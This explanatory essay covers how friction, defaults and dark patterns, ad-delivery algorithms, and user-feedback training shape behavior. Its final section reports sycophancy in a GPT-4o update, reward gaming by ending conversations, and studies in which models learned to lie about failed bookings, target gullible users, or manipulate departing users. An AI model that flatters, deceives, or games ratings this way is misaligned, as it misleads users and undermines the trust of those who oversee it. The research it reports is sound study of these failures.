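Suppose 100 people have just finished an episode of a series. Some would rather watch another and some would rather stop. Let $d$ be the number of seconds of effort a viewer would put in to get the option they prefer, counted as positive if they prefer to continue and negative if they prefer to stop. A viewer continues if

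$$d > c_{\text{continue}} - c_{\text{stop}}$$

where each $c$ is the effort, in seconds, that the option costs. Say the viewers are spread evenly between −50 and +50.

| Design | Cost of continuing | Cost of stopping | Viewers who continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both options equally easy | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Viewer has to find the remote to continue | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Next episode starts by itself | 0 | 10 | 60 |

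None of the 100 viewers has changed their mind about the series. The 20 who are nearly indifferent account for the whole difference between the last two designs. This difference grows over an evening. If viewers choose again after every episode, and their preferences vary independently each time, they watch another 1.5 episodes on average when the next one starts by itself and another 0.67 when they have to find the remote.

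In this model a few seconds matter only to people who are close to indifferent, so it can't explain why someone would keep paying $15 a month to avoid a few minutes of clicking. Procrastination can explain it. Suppose someone pays 50 cents a day for a subscription they no longer want, and they count any cost after today at only four fifths of its full value. They would pay $c$ dollars to avoid the hassle of canceling. Canceling today feels like a cost of $c$, while canceling tomorrow feels like a cost of $0.8(c + 0.5)$, so they cancel today only if $c$ is below $2. They would cancel at once if the hassle were $1, but if it is $3 they decide to do it tomorrow, and the next day they make the same decision. They know throughout that the subscription is worthless to them, yet within a month they have paid $15 to put off $3 of hassle.

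### Added steps, removed steps and defaults

A company can add friction to an option that it wants fewer people to choose. In *Pay Attention*, Michel and Gandon (2024) give the example of Facebook, which always shows the button for liking a post but puts the option to report it at the bottom of a sub-menu. Companies that make cancellation difficult are also adding friction.

Removing friction makes it easier to continue than to stop. Infinite scroll loads more posts before readers get to the bottom, so they never reach an obvious stopping point. Michel and Gandon point out that autoplay requires viewers to act to stop watching, whereas without it they would have to act to continue.

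A default is what happens to people who do nothing. It can matter even if switching takes one click, because many people never notice that they have a choice or see no reason to change what they have. Others take the default as advice. A new employee who stays in the pension plan their employer picked may reasonably assume that the employer compared several. In such cases the default works by changing what people believe, so a strong default effect doesn't prove that people were influenced without changing their minds.

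### A plan that nobody asked for

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested dark patterns, which it defines as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into some action. American adults took an online survey that ended with an offer of a plan covering data protection and identity theft.

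The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version labeled acceptance as recommended and put refusal behind a button for other options. In the aggressive version, people who tried to refuse also had to get through screens about identity theft, with a wait before they could move on. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results in slides on a California government website:

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
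|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the last two figures implies that about an eighth of the people who saw the aggressive version quit before the end. A company that looked only at the people who finished would overestimate how well the design worked.

These results may partly reflect persuasion as well as friction, because the screens about identity theft made claims that could have convinced some people to accept. A second experiment tested tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best, while messages urging people to act immediately did not raise acceptance. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the plan's price made little difference to acceptance when dark patterns were in use. If the screens had mainly persuaded people that the plan was worth having, a higher price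 should have put more of them off.

Only obstruction fits the model of the viewers and the remote. Someone who misreads a trick question accepts because of a false belief about what the button does, and someone who misses hidden terms is wrong about the price. Trick questions and hidden terms change behavior through error rather than argument, often with little effort from anyone.

At the end of the experiment, people answered questions about their mood and how free they had felt to refuse. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without provoking the backlash that the aggressive version did. A company that tracked both sign-ups and complaints might therefore drop the aggressive version and keep the mild one, and it would see no reason in its complaint figures to look further.

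### Netflix without autoplay

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tests friction more cleanly, because turning off autoplay doesn't change the catalog or the recommendations. Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. In 2023, the researchers recruited 76 Americans who regularly used Netflix and told a randomly chosen half to turn autoplay off. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers.

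| Measure | Effect of turning autoplay off, relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between videos within a session | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | No detectable change |

Participants had watched about 50 minutes a day before the study, so an effect of 21 minutes is large. The longer gaps can't explain it directly, since even ten of them would add up to only about four minutes. People evidently used the gaps to stop watching, and they came back to Netflix about as often as before.

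The 21-minute estimate is less certain than it looks. Viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, and the 21 minutes is the difference between a large rise and a smaller one. The researchers judged how unusual that difference was by comparing it with 164 earlier periods of the same length. But those periods overlapped heavily, and six months contain only about 16 separate 11-day periods, so the tests probably overstate how certain the result is. The records also don't show whether anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay can keep adding minutes after they do, so some of the 21-minute difference may be time when they were asleep.

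Participants' views make it hard to call autoplay simply manipulative. Beforehand, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Afterward, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on. One liked not having to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote, and another liked "putting things back like they were", a preference that keeps defaults in place. About a third planned to leave autoplay off, though they hadn't been told that it affected viewing time.

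Some of the people who preferred autoplay off said that having to press a button made them notice how many episodes they had watched. The added friction didn't change their opinion of the series, but it gave them a more accurate idea of how they were spending their evening, so even here a small part of the effect may have come from a change in what they believed.

### Joining Prime and leaving it

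The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, the company's paid membership. It alleged that shoppers could join with one or two clicks, sometimes without realizing it, while canceling took four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options. Members who tried to cancel saw reminders of Prime's benefits, then offers of other plans, and only then a page where they could end the membership. According to the FTC, Amazon called this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

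The FTC's complaint also alleged that Amazon had found that clearer pages would reduce unwanted sign-ups, and that executives slowed, rejected or reversed such changes because they would also reduce subscriptions. If so, the metric counted someone who joined by accident the same as someone who wanted free delivery, and a test of a clearer page would have recorded the loss of accidental members as a failure.

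Amazon denied that it had deceived anyone and said that joining and canceling were clear and simple. It had shortened the cancellation process a few months before the suit. In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Days into the trial, before a jury could decide whether the FTC was right about the company's motives, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and members an easy way to cancel.

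Some of what members saw while canceling was ordinary persuasion. A reminder that Prime includes films can give someone who had forgotten a good reason to stay. But Amazon could have put that reminder next to a cancel button, and the additional pages only gave members more chances to give up on canceling.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2026

On July 10, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram break the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, because their design is addictive. *The EU says autoplay and infinite scroll are illegal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta, which owns both, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Meta has the right to answer the findings before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual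 revenue, or about $12 billion.

In the United States, a group of states had sued Meta in 2023. They alleged that it designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and that it misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from states and territories for up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. About $5 billion of the total depends on rivals, including TikTok and YouTube, taking on similar obligations, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. (Some reports put the figure at $18 billion, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives as the total including a separate agreement with Texas.)

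The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18, and PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the exceptions.

| Feature | What Meta agreed to for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two-hour cap across both apps, which only a parent can lift |
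| Use at night | Block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift |
| Push notifications in school hours | Off from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays from mid-August to mid-June, unless a parent changes the hours |
| Long sessions | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use |
| Autoplay | Stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |
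| Infinite scroll | Not addressed |

Messaging and videos that run at least 22 minutes don't count toward the cap, and the block on notifications during school hours exempts direct messages and security alerts. That block limits when Meta can interrupt teenagers, while most of the other terms make it harder for them to keep using the app once they have opened it.

The states and the Commission both rely on defaults, but they differ over autoplay. The Commission wants it off by default, while the settlement leaves it on. Teenagers can change the setting in either case, but the Netflix study suggests that the default still matters. Before the study, 62% of participants disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, yet all of them had autoplay on. The researchers had excluded people who had ever turned it off, so the share of all users who dislike autoplay but have it on would be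 lower. Many participants may not have known that they could change the setting. The settlement tries to prevent this by requiring the setting to be easy to find and no more than three taps or swipes away.

The settlement also requires Meta to ask teenagers every 90 days, unless they turn the reminders off, whether they want a chronological feed from accounts they follow. PPC Land reports that Meta may not preselect or favor either answer. This comes closer than a default to finding out what people want, but it adds another interruption.

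Meetali Jain of the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too heavily on parental controls and doesn't change the default algorithms designed to keep children on the apps. A cap that only a parent can lift should be hard for a teenager to get around, if Meta knows the user's age. But settings that a parent has to turn on will mostly help teenagers whose parents have time to find those settings.

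### Friction that protects people

Friction often helps people. A prompt such as "Delete 4,000 photos?" takes a second to answer and occasionally saves years of pictures. Few people would want a bank to make large transfers as easy as possible, and some add friction on purpose by putting their phone in another room at bedtime. In the time-limit experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants were willing to give up money to keep a tool that restricted their own use.

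Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen tested a milder form of this in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023). People install one sec to cut down on certain apps. When they try to open one of those apps, one sec makes them pause briefly and then lets them go on or turn back. Over six weeks, 280 users turned back in 36% of their attempts, and by the end they were trying to open these apps 37% less often than in the first week. Some of the decline might have happened without one sec, since people who install it already want to cut down, and the results are weak evidence about people who don't want to change. Still, a pause of a few seconds was often enough for users to act on an intention they already had instead of following a habit.

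A pause before opening Instagram and an extra page before leaving Prime both work by adding a step, so counting clicks doesn't show how they differ. It is more useful to compare the mistakes they prevent and how much harm each mistake would do. Someone who cancels Prime by accident can rejoin in a minute, but someone who joins by accident may pay about $15 a month until they notice. A design meant to protect shoppers would therefore put the extra step before joining, but the FTC alleged that Amazon put it before cancelling. It also matters whether people control the friction. Users of one sec can delete it whenever they like, while Prime members could not skip the extra pages.

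About half of the Netflix participants who had lived without autoplay wanted it back, so a rule that turned it off permanently would make their evenings slightly worse. Letting people try both versions and then choose, with neither option preselected, would respect the preferences of those who want autoplay and those who don't better than any single setting. This would work less well for someone who chooses autoplay in the morning and regrets it at midnight, so some people might prefer a setting they can't change on the spot.

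The settlement requires Meta to build the pauses, but Meta earns money when people ignore them. If Meta tested many designs that met the requirement and kept the one that reduced use least, it would probably end up with a pause that teenagers dismiss without thinking. The settlement includes some safeguards against this. According to PPC Land, the pauses must be at least as prominent as a set of agreed examples and must become longer or more prominent as use continues, and Meta must give an independent auditor data on how they perform. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses. It can still redesign them at its discretion, so their effectiveness will depend largely on whether the auditor looks at how many teenagers saw a pause or at how many put the phone down.

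## Advertising: choosing the audience instead of changing minds

Advertisers pay for many of the feeds and videos described so far, and the systems that place their ads are optimizers too. An ad system can influence the people who see its ads. It can also raise its outcome metric without changing anyone's behavior, by showing an ad to people who were about to buy the product anyway.

### From a goal to an audience

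Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, describe how Meta decides who sees an ad:

1. The advertiser picks a goal, such as purchases or simply being seen, and sets a budget, a bid and a broad audience.
2. Each time someone in that audience could see an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person.
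3. Models predict how likely the person is to do what each advertiser wants, and how good each ad will seem to them.
4. The system combines these predictions with the bids and shows the ad with the highest total.
5. People's responses feed into later predictions.

As in a feed, the ranking depends on predicted responses. In a simplified version, an ad's score is what the advertiser would pay for a purchase multiplied by the predicted chance of one. Suppose a shoe shop would pay $10. Its ad scores $2.05 for a regular customer who has a 20.5% chance of buying after seeing it, and 15 cents for a stranger with a 1.5% chance. The ad will win far more auctions for regular customers.

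But the ad's effect on a person of type $x$, which advertisers call lift, is a difference between two chances:

$$\text{lift}(x) = P(\text{buy} \mid \text{ad}, x) - P(\text{buy} \mid \text{no ad}, x)$$

Say the shop has 10,000 regular customers, 20% of whom will buy this week without an ad. Another 90,000 people have never shopped there, and 0.5% of them will buy without an ad. The shop has $5,000, enough to show the ad to 10,000 people.

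| Who sees the ad | Purchases reported | Purchases caused | Cost per reported purchase | Cost per caused purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 2,050 | 50 | $2.44 | $100 |
| Strangers | 150 | 100 | $33.33 | $50 |

A system rewarded for purchases by people who saw the ad will show it to regular customers rather than strangers. This choice increases the purchases it reports to almost 14 times as many, but halves the number of purchases the ad causes.

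An analyst who compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't will make the same mistake. Regular customers who saw it bought 20.5% of the time and strangers who didn't bought 0.5% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points. Only half a point of that gap is the ad's effect on regular customers, and the other 19.5 points were there before the ad ran. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) splits such comparisons into these two parts. It also illustrates a case in which the algorithm favors people who buy a lot anyway over people the ad would influence more.

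An optimizer doesn't have to work this way. LinkedIn's earlier notification rule compared the chance of a visit with and without a message, and an advertiser could pay for the difference an ad makes. But measuring that difference requires withholding the ad from a random group of people who would otherwise have seen it.

### Ads for people already on their way

eBay used to buy ads on search engines that appeared when people searched for its own name. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report large field experiments at the company, which found that these ads had no measurable short-term benefit. The likely reason is that someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already going there, and can click the ordinary result if there is no ad.

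Other search ads had a milder version of the same problem. People who click on them tend to have already decided to buy, so estimates made without an experiment credit the ads with purchases that would have happened anyway. In the experiments, the returns from paid search were a fraction of those estimates. An unknown shop might get more from its ads than eBay did, since customers can't search for a name they don't know.

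Meta offers advertisers an experiment that deals with this problem, called a lift test. It measures a campaign's total effect by randomly assigning some users to a holdout group that doesn't see the campaign. The auction runs as usual for everyone, but when the ad wins a place on a holdout user's screen, the system shows the runner-up instead. The same algorithm therefore picks the audience in both groups. Burtch and colleagues compared the two groups in 3,204 lift tests on 86 user characteristics. Only 0.16% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Like other A/B tests, a lift test can show that a campaign caused purchases, but not how it did so.

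### Two ads, two audiences

An advertiser might run an A/B test on the platform to find out which of two messages works better. The test randomizes only which ad each user is eligible to see. The platform's algorithm then chooses, separately for each ad, which of the eligible users will see it. Researchers call the resulting difference between the audiences divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz show that choosing the audience can make the better ad lose. In their example, a company tests an ad full of words against an ad full of numbers on an audience of poets and quants. The effects below can be read as extra purchases per 100 people who see the ad.

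| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of quants in the ad's audience | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average effect if both audiences were 57% quants | 23 | 20 |

The words ad works better than the numbers ad for both poets and quants, but the numbers ad scores higher in the test because quants respond more to either ad and the algorithm showed the numbers ad to more of them. Adding a holdout for each ad doesn't fix the comparison, because each measured effect is already correct for the audience that ad reached, and the two audiences still differ.

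Braun and Schwartz encountered this in 2018 while testing recruitment ads for the city of Detroit on Facebook. All the ads targeted everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of city hall. Ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, went to an audience that was 52.2% female, while ads for patrol officers, with a man in the foreground, went to one that was 47.4% female. The gap is small, but advertisers can see only the age and gender of the people they reached, and the algorithm also uses much information that they can't see.

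Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta and found that 22% of the differences between the two ads' audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. Some advertisers had caused these differences themselves by giving the two ads different goals or budgets. But among tests with identical goals, audience settings, budgets and bids, the share was still 14.4% when the goal was an action such as a purchase, and 5.1% when the goal was to make people aware of something.

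The two teams disagree about whether anyone can fix divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz say that it makes it impossible to isolate the effect of an ad's content, and that platforms have no incentive to turn it off because it makes money. Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, reply that advertisers can greatly reduce it, mainly by optimizing for reach instead of purchases, fixing where the ads appear, and showing each person the ad about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests in their sample met their strictest criteria. They then found 17 more from the previous two years, and detected no overall imbalance in either group. Their check is fairly convincing, since it included the 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to describe each user when ranking ads. But finding so few qualifying tests suggests that hardly any advertiser uses these settings. Both teams would agree that an ordinary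 platform test can't show which message is more persuasive.

Many advertisers don't need to know whether an ad did better because of its content or because of who saw it. A company that wants the ad that will sell most on Meta should count the algorithm's choice of audience as part of the result, because the algorithm will also choose the audience when the campaign runs in full. But it would be a mistake for the company to conclude from that result that customers care more about numbers than words, and to rewrite its brochures accordingly.

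### A photograph and an interest rate

Inflated purchase counts and mismatched audiences are evidence of selection. They show that an outcome metric can rise without anyone being influenced, so they can't support the claim that optimizers find ways to change behavior other than argument. Evidence for that claim has to come from experiments in which the sender, not an algorithm, decides who gets which version.

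In 2003, a South African lender mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients, randomly varying the interest rate, the deadline and eight features of the letter, including a photograph of a smiling person. *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) reports that 8.5% of clients applied before their deadline. Cutting the monthly interest rate by one percentage point raised the share who applied by 0.29 percentage points. Using a photograph of a woman instead of a man raised it by 0.57 points, about as much as a two-point rate cut. The average rate offered was about 8% a month, so a two-point cut would reduce the interest by a quarter, saving the borrower 80 rand on a typical four-month loan of 1,000 rand.

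This often-repeated result is much less precise than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the photograph's effect runs from 0.06 to 1.08 points, equivalent to a rate cut of 0.2 to 3.7 points. Of the 13 content variations the researchers tested, only three had a clear effect: including the photograph, showing one example loan instead of four, and not suggesting a use for the money. Together, the 13 variations were on the edge of statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.07. The researchers calculated that the experiment could detect only effects equivalent to a rate cut of two to three points, and the effects that show up in such an experiment tend to be overestimates. The photograph had a clear effect among men but not among women, though the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

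A photograph could also carry information. Each letter with a photograph named a real employee of the same race and gender as the person pictured, so a client might have expected to deal with someone similar. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the clients had all borrowed from the lender within the past two years and knew what its branches were like. They think it more likely that the photograph appealed to intuition. The joint effect of the features they had classed as intuitive was close to statistically significant, while that of the features meant to make people deliberate was not. They call this evidence suggestive. It is weak, because leaving out a suggested use for the loan belonged to the second group and worked about as well as the photograph.

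### A name in the subject line

Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018), in *Personalization in Email Marketing*, tested something even less informative, the recipient's own name. They worked with three organizations and sent emails to millions of people. In the main experiment, for a test-preparation company, adding the name to the subject line had these effects:

| Share of recipients who | Without the name | With the name |
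|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 9.05% | 10.80% |
| Became a sales lead | 0.39% | 0.51% |
| Unsubscribed | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Someone who sees their own name in an email about a test-preparation course learns nothing new about the course. At most, they learn that the sender has their details, which might suggest that the email is relevant to them. The name probably works first by getting their attention.

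If the extra people who opened the email had become leads at the same rate as other openers, the share of leads would have risen to about 0.47%. The increase in opens therefore accounts for roughly three fifths of the gain in leads. The rest came from openers becoming leads at a higher rate, which fits the researchers' explanation that the name made people put more effort into processing the rest of the message.

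That message contained ordinary information. According to Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*, the company offered some recipients a discount, which raised the number of leads only when the subject line included the person's name. A student who opens the email, finds a discount and decides that the course is worth the money has been influenced through an accurate belief. The name drew attention to the email, but part of its effect on sales came from the beliefs people formed by reading it, much as a hotel's place in a list affects which hotel pages travelers read.

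### Prices, deadlines and reminders

The loan experiment is also good evidence for informative advertising. The interest rate's effect was nearly six standard errors from zero, while the photograph's was just over two. Clients who received a better offer understood that it was better and applied more often.

The deadline mattered more than anything else in the letter. Two extra weeks raised applications by about three percentage points, as much as a ten-point cut in the monthly rate and about five times the photograph's estimated effect. Bertrand and colleagues found no evidence that short deadlines, which many marketers use to hurry people along, increased applications. The simplest explanation is that a longer offer is more useful to someone who may need money next month or can't get to a branch this week. Some people may also have opened the letter after a short deadline had passed, in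 which case the extra time removed an obstacle rather than informing them.

In some letters, accurate information about how much more a competitor's loan would cost had no detectable effect on applications. The letters may also have reminded people who already had good reason to borrow, but we can't tell from the experiment how often, because every client in it received one. Targeting can also make advertising more informative. A landscaper who plants gardens that need little water will inform more people by advertising to those who want such a garden than by advertising to everyone.

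By the experiment's estimates, the photograph and the lower rate would each bring in just under 60 extra applications for every 10,000 letters, but the photograph cost the lender almost nothing. The lender would have to give the lower rate to everyone, including the 850 or so people who would have applied without it, and would earn about 80 rand less on a typical loan. A team that tested both changes for their effect on profit would probably keep the photograph, and its borrowers would go on paying the higher rate.

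## Chatbots and AI agents trained or selected on user response

A chatbot can adapt each message to what the person has just said, whereas the lender in the loan experiment had to finish its letters before anyone read them. The chatbot's developer can also use people's reactions to change how it behaves with everyone.

User response influences language models in three main ways. Developers can use people's ratings of a model's replies as a reward in training. They can also run A/B tests between finished versions and release the one people like or use more. Managers consider product metrics, such as the share of users who return each day, when deciding what to build next.

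### Ratings as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses ratings to train ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets, as in a feed's ranking formula.

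Suppose a developer's main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users would rate them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the model learns to give the honest reply. If the developer adds users' ratings with a weight of *w*, the flattering reply has the higher total score once *w* passes 0.5, where 0.8 + 0.5*w* equals 0.6 + 0.9*w*. The model then learns to flatter, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher.

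*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test in which developers rewarded a chat model for replies that seemed likely to get a "Love" reaction from users. With a moderate weight on this reward, users gave 9.7% more Love reactions than before, and with a heavy weight they gave 28% more. The largest gains came in emotional conversations, such as role-play and relationship support. But with the heavy weight, the model also learned to raise the metric in a way the developers didn't want, by ending conversations unnecessarily. This may have worked because people often send a heart when they say goodbye.

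### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the process, based on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

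OpenAI had changed several parts of the training, including how it used memory and fresh data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them too readily). The company believes the new reward probably made this worse, because users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

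Before the release, staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and said that it felt off. One team member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. By both accounts, the good test results outweighed the staff's concerns. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the staff had only their impressions to weigh against several favorable numbers.

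OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained about its absurd praise. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem, which implies that the previous version was also too sycophantic.

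The A/B tests had shown that users liked HH, and most of them may well have. A person in such a test sees only their own conversations, and people accept praise for their own ideas more easily than they take seriously a screenshot of praise for someone else's. The tests also covered a limited time. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

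OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, add sycophancy tests, and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, praised users less and challenged delusional beliefs more. Some users found it cold. Despite the added checks, OpenAI still had a target for usage. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

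OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that about 100,000 people may still have been using it every day, and that some protested. The protesters had by then heard the criticism of the model and still wanted it, which is some evidence that they approved of their own use, though their loyalty could also be a habit.

### Flattery and false beliefs

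Sycophancy can influence people with or without persuading them. "Your idea is brilliant" is a claim, and a user who believes it may return because they think the chatbot has good judgment. But praise can also be pleasant to a user who doesn't believe it. OpenAI's tests recorded preferences and return visits, so they couldn't distinguish these two effects.

User ratings of another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, suggest that false beliefs matter. *Who's in Charge* (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations. An AI classifier flagged those that might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by agreeing that strangers were spying on them or by scripting a breakup message word for word. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief.

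Users gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written. The classifier found many of these cases because the users said they regretted what they had done. This suggests that users give low ratings when they regret the chatbot's influence in time to say so, but high ratings when it leaves them with false beliefs they haven't discovered. However, the evidence is observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated better advice.

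A bias in users' ratings also may not carry over into a model. In a separate test, the researchers used a standard preference model, which scores replies during training and had learned to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. They had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited bad advice. Its choices did not substantially change the share of potentially distorting replies. The 360 prompts were artificial, and the researchers call their classifier noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

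### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model trains on user feedback that it can exploit. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies as good or bad. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training on those ratings.

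| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for giving in | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | Say that it succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
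| Someone with strong political views asks a question | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

Few real people seeking help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it. The researchers therefore changed the therapy simulation so that only 2% of users did, while everyone else rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and to act appropriately with the vast majority of others. It identified the 2% from hints in their background information that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It could still identify them in another version without that particular hint.

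The mathematics of the reward explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose that good advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%, respectively. If 2% of users are susceptible, the three possible policies earn these average ratings:

| Policy | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 69.2% |
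| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 70.4% |

Targeting susceptible users is the best policy, although it raises the average by only 1.2 percentage points. As long as the model can recognize these users, their ratings determine how it learns to treat them. If there are fewer of them, the model has fewer of their ratings to learn from, but those ratings all reinforce the same behavior. A team watching the average would see a small improvement and have no reason to worry.

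Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking simulation, the model then stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This allowed it to avoid bad ratings without making a false statement.

Experiments with simulated users can show how exploitable ratings affect training, but not how often real people give such ratings. The researchers decided in advance what each kind of user would reward, and they acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, especially the good experiences that follow harmful choices. Simulated users also don't have regrets the next day, switch to another chatbot, or post complaints that embarrass the company, as GPT-4o's users did. Most conversations lasted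 one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer conversations would make the problem worse.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what these characters do when someone tries to leave. The team held 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and said goodbye after four exchanges of messages. The farewell was scripted, and GPT-4o wrote the user's other messages.

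On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used what the researchers class as emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the character would suffer. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none, so the share across all 1,200 farewells was 31%.

The researchers then ran experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five replies modeled on the apps' own. They could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another, people read the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent them.

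| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
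| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people in the app for only 82 more seconds. It didn't make them more likely to want to quit the app, so a company that tested all six replies for both engagement and desire to quit would keep it.

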